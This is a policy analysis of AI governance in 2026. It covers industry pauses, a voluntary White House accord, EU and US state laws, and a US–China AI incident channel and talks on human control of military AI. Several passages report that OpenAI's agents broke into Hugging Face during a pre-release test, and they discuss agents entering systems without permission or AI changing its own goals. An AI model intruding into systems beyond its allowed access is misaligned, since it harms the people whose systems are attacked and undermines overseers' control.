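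Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to turn separate pauses into a joint effort. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic adopted the first measure without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, which is coordination on a small scale. The second would require the companies to give up far more, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

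On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee on safety and an outside auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

### What the law requires

Binding rules exist mostly in the European Union and a few American states.

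| Law | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Companies that offer AI models in the EU | For models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for the largest companies | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers |
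| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's law on AI in employment, since January 2026 | Employers in the state | Tell workers when AI plays a part in decisions such as hiring, and avoid discrimination |

The Illinois employment law deals with harm that is already happening, while the other three also cover catastrophic risks. None of the four laws limits how capable a model may be. They mostly require companies to write down how they manage risks and to tell officials when something goes wrong. The EU goes furthest, since the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. In 2026, though, the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that selects job applicants, until December 2027 or later.

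Lawmakers passed most of these rules before the incidents of 2026, so arguments about AI risk were enough to produce legal duties. But those duties are fairly cheap to meet, because a large AI company can write a safety framework for a tiny fraction of what it spends on training.

### A hotline with no agreed emergencies

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the dialogue. Including AI in the trade talks gave it the attention of senior officials and a regular schedule, but it also means that trade disputes could disrupt the dialogue. The current tariff truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

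Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement in Washington later that month. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting would take place by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' texts, which are almost identical. In both, the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

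It isn't clear whether the break-in at Hugging Face led to this agreement. American officials had wanted a channel since May, two months before the attack, but the attack gave the two governments a concrete example of when they might use one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent entering websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

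If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese hospital in this way, Chinese officials would see that the attack came from the United States and might assume that the government had ordered it. A quick message from Washington could stop them from retaliating, but Washington might not know the cause in time. OpenAI needed about a week to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

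Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents. The American state laws are a start, but they don't fit this purpose well. In California, the reports go to a state emergency office, and companies normally have 15 days to file them, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Even 24 hours could be too long during a crisis between nuclear powers.

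The US and Chinese governments haven't publicly settled how the channel will work. In September, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* from 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, listed what the next talks would need to define: what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if one side stays silent. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

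Bessent described somewhat wider aims in a speech on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet Caixin, wants the talks to move on to requirements that developers must meet before they release a system. Such requirements would address the cause of an incident, whereas an alert can only limit the damage afterwards. They would also be much harder to agree on, because they would impose rules on each country's companies.

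The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, before the three-way meeting with Putin that produced the nuclear declaration. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

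The Chinese account is vaguer and has nothing specific on military AI. According to Global Times (2026), which relied on the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. The two accounts are compatible, since human control of all AI would include weapons. But only the American one describes a military commitment, which matters because a government can more easily abandon a promise it never published.

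Bessent's wording also leaves room for disagreement. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first says that humans should take part in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, raises the related question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

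If Bessent's account is right, the two presidents' promise is broader than the one made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both countries' armed forces want to make decisions faster, which will make a broad promise hard to keep. In September Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, had announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

Trump gave a third version. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he announced "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety, but he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". In Shenzhen he had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

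Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. It already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and the new rules also stop Chinese companies from renting them in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. In Geneva in 2024, the dispute over chips had displaced discussion of safety. This time both leaders discussed AI risk despite the dispute, which may mean that Beijing now takes the danger more seriously. It may also mean that the AI talks require so little of either government that neither has a reason to leave them.

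The dispute continued after the summit, and in early December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The new American controls have reportedly slowed some Chinese models. They also give Chinese companies more reason to use domestic chips, which outside inspectors would find harder to count if the two countries ever wanted to limit compute.

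China has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. If it adopts these controls, both China and the United States will restrict who can get dangerous technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear exports in the 1970s.

### Confidence-building, or arms control?

War on the Rocks argues that the September agreements are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They leave both countries free to build whatever they like and contain no means of verification or enforcement.

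Governments have used such measures for decades. The United States used the Moscow hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep the superpowers from misjudging each other. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up permanent centres for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended these to cyber incidents. President Obama used the system in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

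The hotline may have been an early sign of cooperation without being a cause of it. Limits on weapons came after the hotline, but that order is weaker evidence for optimism than it seems. The partial test ban followed the hotline by two months, although negotiations on a test ban had begun in 1958. The Cuban missile crisis made both governments more willing to compromise and probably helped bring about both agreements. Limits on long-range missiles took another nine years.

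AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who controls it. A Cold War leader using the hotline commanded the missiles under discussion, but private companies own most frontier AI, so an American president might first have to ask a company what its system was doing.

Confidence-building measures are also easy to drop. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that a European agreement called for. War on the Rocks adds that governments can come to treat the negotiations as an achievement in themselves. But even a broken promise can be useful, because a rival's sudden decision to stop sharing information may be an early warning of trouble.

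Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve for now. He says China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up.

### Four questions about the record

The table applies the four questions about coordination to the main AI agreements.

| Agreement | Was there an agreement? | Did the parties that mattered join? | Have they complied? | Is the danger lower because of it? |
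|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledges in Seoul, 2024 | Yes, in writing | Most leading American companies, few Chinese ones | Partly; critics dispute Google's record | Perhaps slightly |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Yes | The United States and China | Outsiders can't check | Unknown |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | In principle | Yes | No known alerts so far | Not yet |
| Human role in military AI, 2026 | Only in the American account | Yes, if that account is right | Outsiders can't check | Unknown |
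| White House accord, 2026 | Yes, voluntary | Six American companies | Too early to judge | Unknown |

Participation in AI agreements is better than it was for many older threats. The United States and China, which have most of the world's compute, take part in three of the five AI agreements, while France and China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for its first two decades. But the AI agreements require almost nothing of their members, far less than that treaty did, which makes it easier to attract members.

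The strongest evidence that the agreements have reduced danger comes from testing. Government institutes have examined models before release and reported weaknesses, which companies can then fix. This probably prevents some misuse. It did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents broke in during a test, before any public release. The pauses of 2026 protected people more directly while they lasted, but they were not part of any agreement.

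### The case against limits

American opponents of limits on AI argue that the country's lead is its best protection. Trump says that "whoever wins SI wins." Bessent says that Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks and that American laboratories must stay at the frontier to defend against them. He sees no conflict between staying at the frontier and keeping humans in charge of major military operations.

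Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, warns in the Los Angeles Times that China could again present itself as the weaker party and win easier terms. American officials now regret some earlier bargains with Beijing, including those over China's entry to the World Trade Organization and over hacking. Leaders of China's top laboratories say they are short of compute, so an equal limit on large training runs might make the United States give up a lead that China could not quickly overcome. This is a serious objection to caps on capability, but a much weaker one to a warning channel, which would not affect that lead.

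For opponents in China, a pause would stop their companies while they were behind, much as the Baruch Plan would have stopped Soviet physicists. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that development mattered more than anything, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their designed limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to letting powerful people with interests at stake set the pace. He prefers an approach like civil aviation's, with safety standards and compulsory reporting of incidents.

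Gao's exception matters because systems that change their own goals are what people who fear loss of control have in mind. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, said that AI had already begun to help improve itself. He isn't a government negotiator, but his statement contrasts sharply with what Chinese delegates reportedly said in Geneva two years earlier. These experts reject a general slowdown but accept some of the rules that a narrower agreement would need.

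Opinion in Washington is divided too. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of far more capable systems. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

Presidents Trump and Xi can next talk at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which would be their fourth meeting since May, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. The United States, as host, has chosen three priorities for the summit, which are less regulation, affordable and secure energy supplies, and innovation in AI and other new technologies, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *G20* (2026). In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that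 American officials had cut back the agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Any new step on AI safety is therefore more likely to come from their private conversation than from the G20 as a whole, and tariffs will take up some of that conversation.
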